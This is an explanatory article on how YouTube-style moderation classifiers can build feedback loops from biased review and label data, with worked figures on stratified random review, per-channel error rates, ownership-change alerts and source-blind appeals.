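YouTube's *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels* tells creators to declare sponsored videos. On September 3, 2026, YouTube announced that in the coming months it would also start to detect undeclared brand deals in new uploads and might label those videos automatically. Creators "may have the option" to override a wrong label. PPC Land notes that YouTube has published neither the signals its detection systems use nor their expected false positive rate. It adds that the task is hard because a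 brand deal leaves nothing like the watermark or identifying metadata that an AI-generated video may carry.

Videos that creators have declared as sponsored would be the obvious training data for such a detector. YouTube hasn't said whether it uses them. If it does, most of the positive examples would come from channels that declare their deals, and a detector that relied on the source would mainly mislabel those channels' unsponsored videos as sponsored. Channels that hide every deal would have no videos labeled as sponsored in the training data. A developer could test for this shortcut by having people judge undeclared videos from both kinds of channel.

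### How review can make a record worse

A deployed classifier can create a feedback loop, because its decisions affect which videos people review, and those reviews often become the next training labels.

Suppose channels A and B each upload 1,000 videos a month, and 5% of each channel's videos break the rules. The platform can review 400 videos a month. After an early complaint about A, it reviews 300 of A's videos and 100 of B's, chosen at random, and finds 15 violations on A and five on B. If it divides each month's reviews in proportion to the violations found the month before, A keeps getting 300. After a year, A has 180 recorded violations and B has 60, although both channels break the rules at the same rate.

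If the developer treats unreviewed videos as harmless, the training data will show a violation rate of 1.5% for A and 0.5% for B. Training on these data pushes a classifier to rate A's videos as more likely to violate, and those scores will send still more of them to reviewers. The imbalance also grows if the platform reacts more strongly to bad records. For example, if it divides reviews in proportion to the square of the violations found, A gets 360 of the 400 reviews in the second month and about 395 in the third.

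Dividing violations by the number of videos reviewed gives the correct 5% for both channels, but only because the reviewers chose videos at random within each channel. If they had reviewed only the highest-scoring videos, this rate would be misleading too.

Viewers' opinions could create a similar loop. The Next Web reports that in March 2026 YouTube began testing a pop-up that asks viewers how much a video feels like AI slop, and that it's unclear how the company will use the answers. A viewer who has heard that a channel publishes slop may rate its next video as slop for that reason. If a platform trained a classifier on such ratings, the labels would partly reflect the channel's reputation.

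### Random review and error rates by source

To break the loop, the operator has to review some videos at random, whatever their score and whoever made them. A purely random sample would contain very few violations, so sampling separately from four groups and then scaling up the results is more efficient. In the example below, the platform receives 100,000 videos in a month and reviews 1,000 of them without showing reviewers the source.

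| Channel and decision | Uploaded | Reviewed | Violating, of those reviewed | Estimated total violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged channel, video flagged | 3,000 | 200 | 120 | 1,800 |
| Flagged channel, video passed | 7,000 | 200 | 4 | 140 |
| Other channel, video flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 140 | 1,400 |
| Other channel, video passed | 88,000 | 400 | 4 | 880 |

In the flagged channels, an estimated 8,060 videos are harmless and the classifier flagged 1,200 of them, a false positive rate of 14.9%. In the other channels the rate is 0.7%. The difference of about 14 percentage points is a warning, and comparing matched videos can show whether it is a true source gap. The classifier also caught 93% of violations in the flagged channels but only 61% in the others.

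The scaling matters because violations make up 26.8% of the reviewed videos but only an estimated 4.2% of all uploads. The reviews of passed videos matter just as much, because without them the operator could not estimate how many violations were missed in other channels. The estimate of 880 is based on only four videos, so the 95% interval for recall in those channels is wide, from about 38% to 85%. To narrow it, the operator should combine several months of reviews or assign more reviews to passed videos from those channels.

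Error rates for single channels are even less reliable. Suppose the average false positive rate is 5% and the classifier flags five of a channel's 20 harmless videos. Chance alone would produce five or more flags only about 0.26% of the time, but on a platform that checks 1,000 channels this way, two or three would reach that number by chance. Such a result justifies reviewing more of the channel's videos before concluding that the classifier is biased against it.

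### Alerts when a source changes

The operator should also watch for signs that a channel has a new owner. Cuevas and colleagues found that channels for sale tended to change their handle, title and description all within about 36 hours. A similar cluster of changes could trigger an alert. The timing is approximate because the researchers checked each channel only every three days.

A change of handle alone is a weaker signal. In a separate sample of about 1.4 million channels, 10,200 changed their handle between two checks roughly three months apart, and the researchers estimate that only about a third of these had been repurposed. An alert based on the handle would be wrong about two thirds of the time. That error rate is acceptable if the alert only leads to a review of the next few uploads, but not if it leads to a penalty. A buyer may also keep the old handle, so sudden changes in language,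 subject or upload rate are worth tracking too.

After a confirmed change of owner, the operator can reset the channel's source odds to the platform's overall odds and build a new record from there, so that the old record, good or bad, no longer affects the channel. To stop people from escaping a penalty with a fake sale, the operator can attach the old record to the previous owner's other channels.

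### Appeals judged without sight of the source

Reviewers deciding an appeal about a video should not see the channel's name, its record or the classifier's score. Otherwise a bad record can influence both the original decision and the appeal. Mixing in videos that aren't under appeal keeps reviewers from guessing which decision is in dispute. If the appeal concerns a whole channel, reviewers can judge a random sample of its videos in the same way. They should see the videos together only if the alleged violation is repetition.

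The share of successful appeals is worth recording for each group of channels, but it's a poor substitute for random review. Creators don't appeal when the classifier wrongly passes their videos, and some creators whose videos are wrongly flagged give up or never find out. Kurzgesagt noticed the problem in its viewing figures and had contacts at YouTube who could explain it. A small channel might not notice the same problem in its figures or have anyone at YouTube to ask.

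Successful appeals also supply useful training examples, because many involve harmless videos from flagged channels. The developer should add some to the training set with corrected labels and keep the rest for testing. Appeals shouldn't replace the random sample, because they overrepresent creators with the time and confidence to complain.
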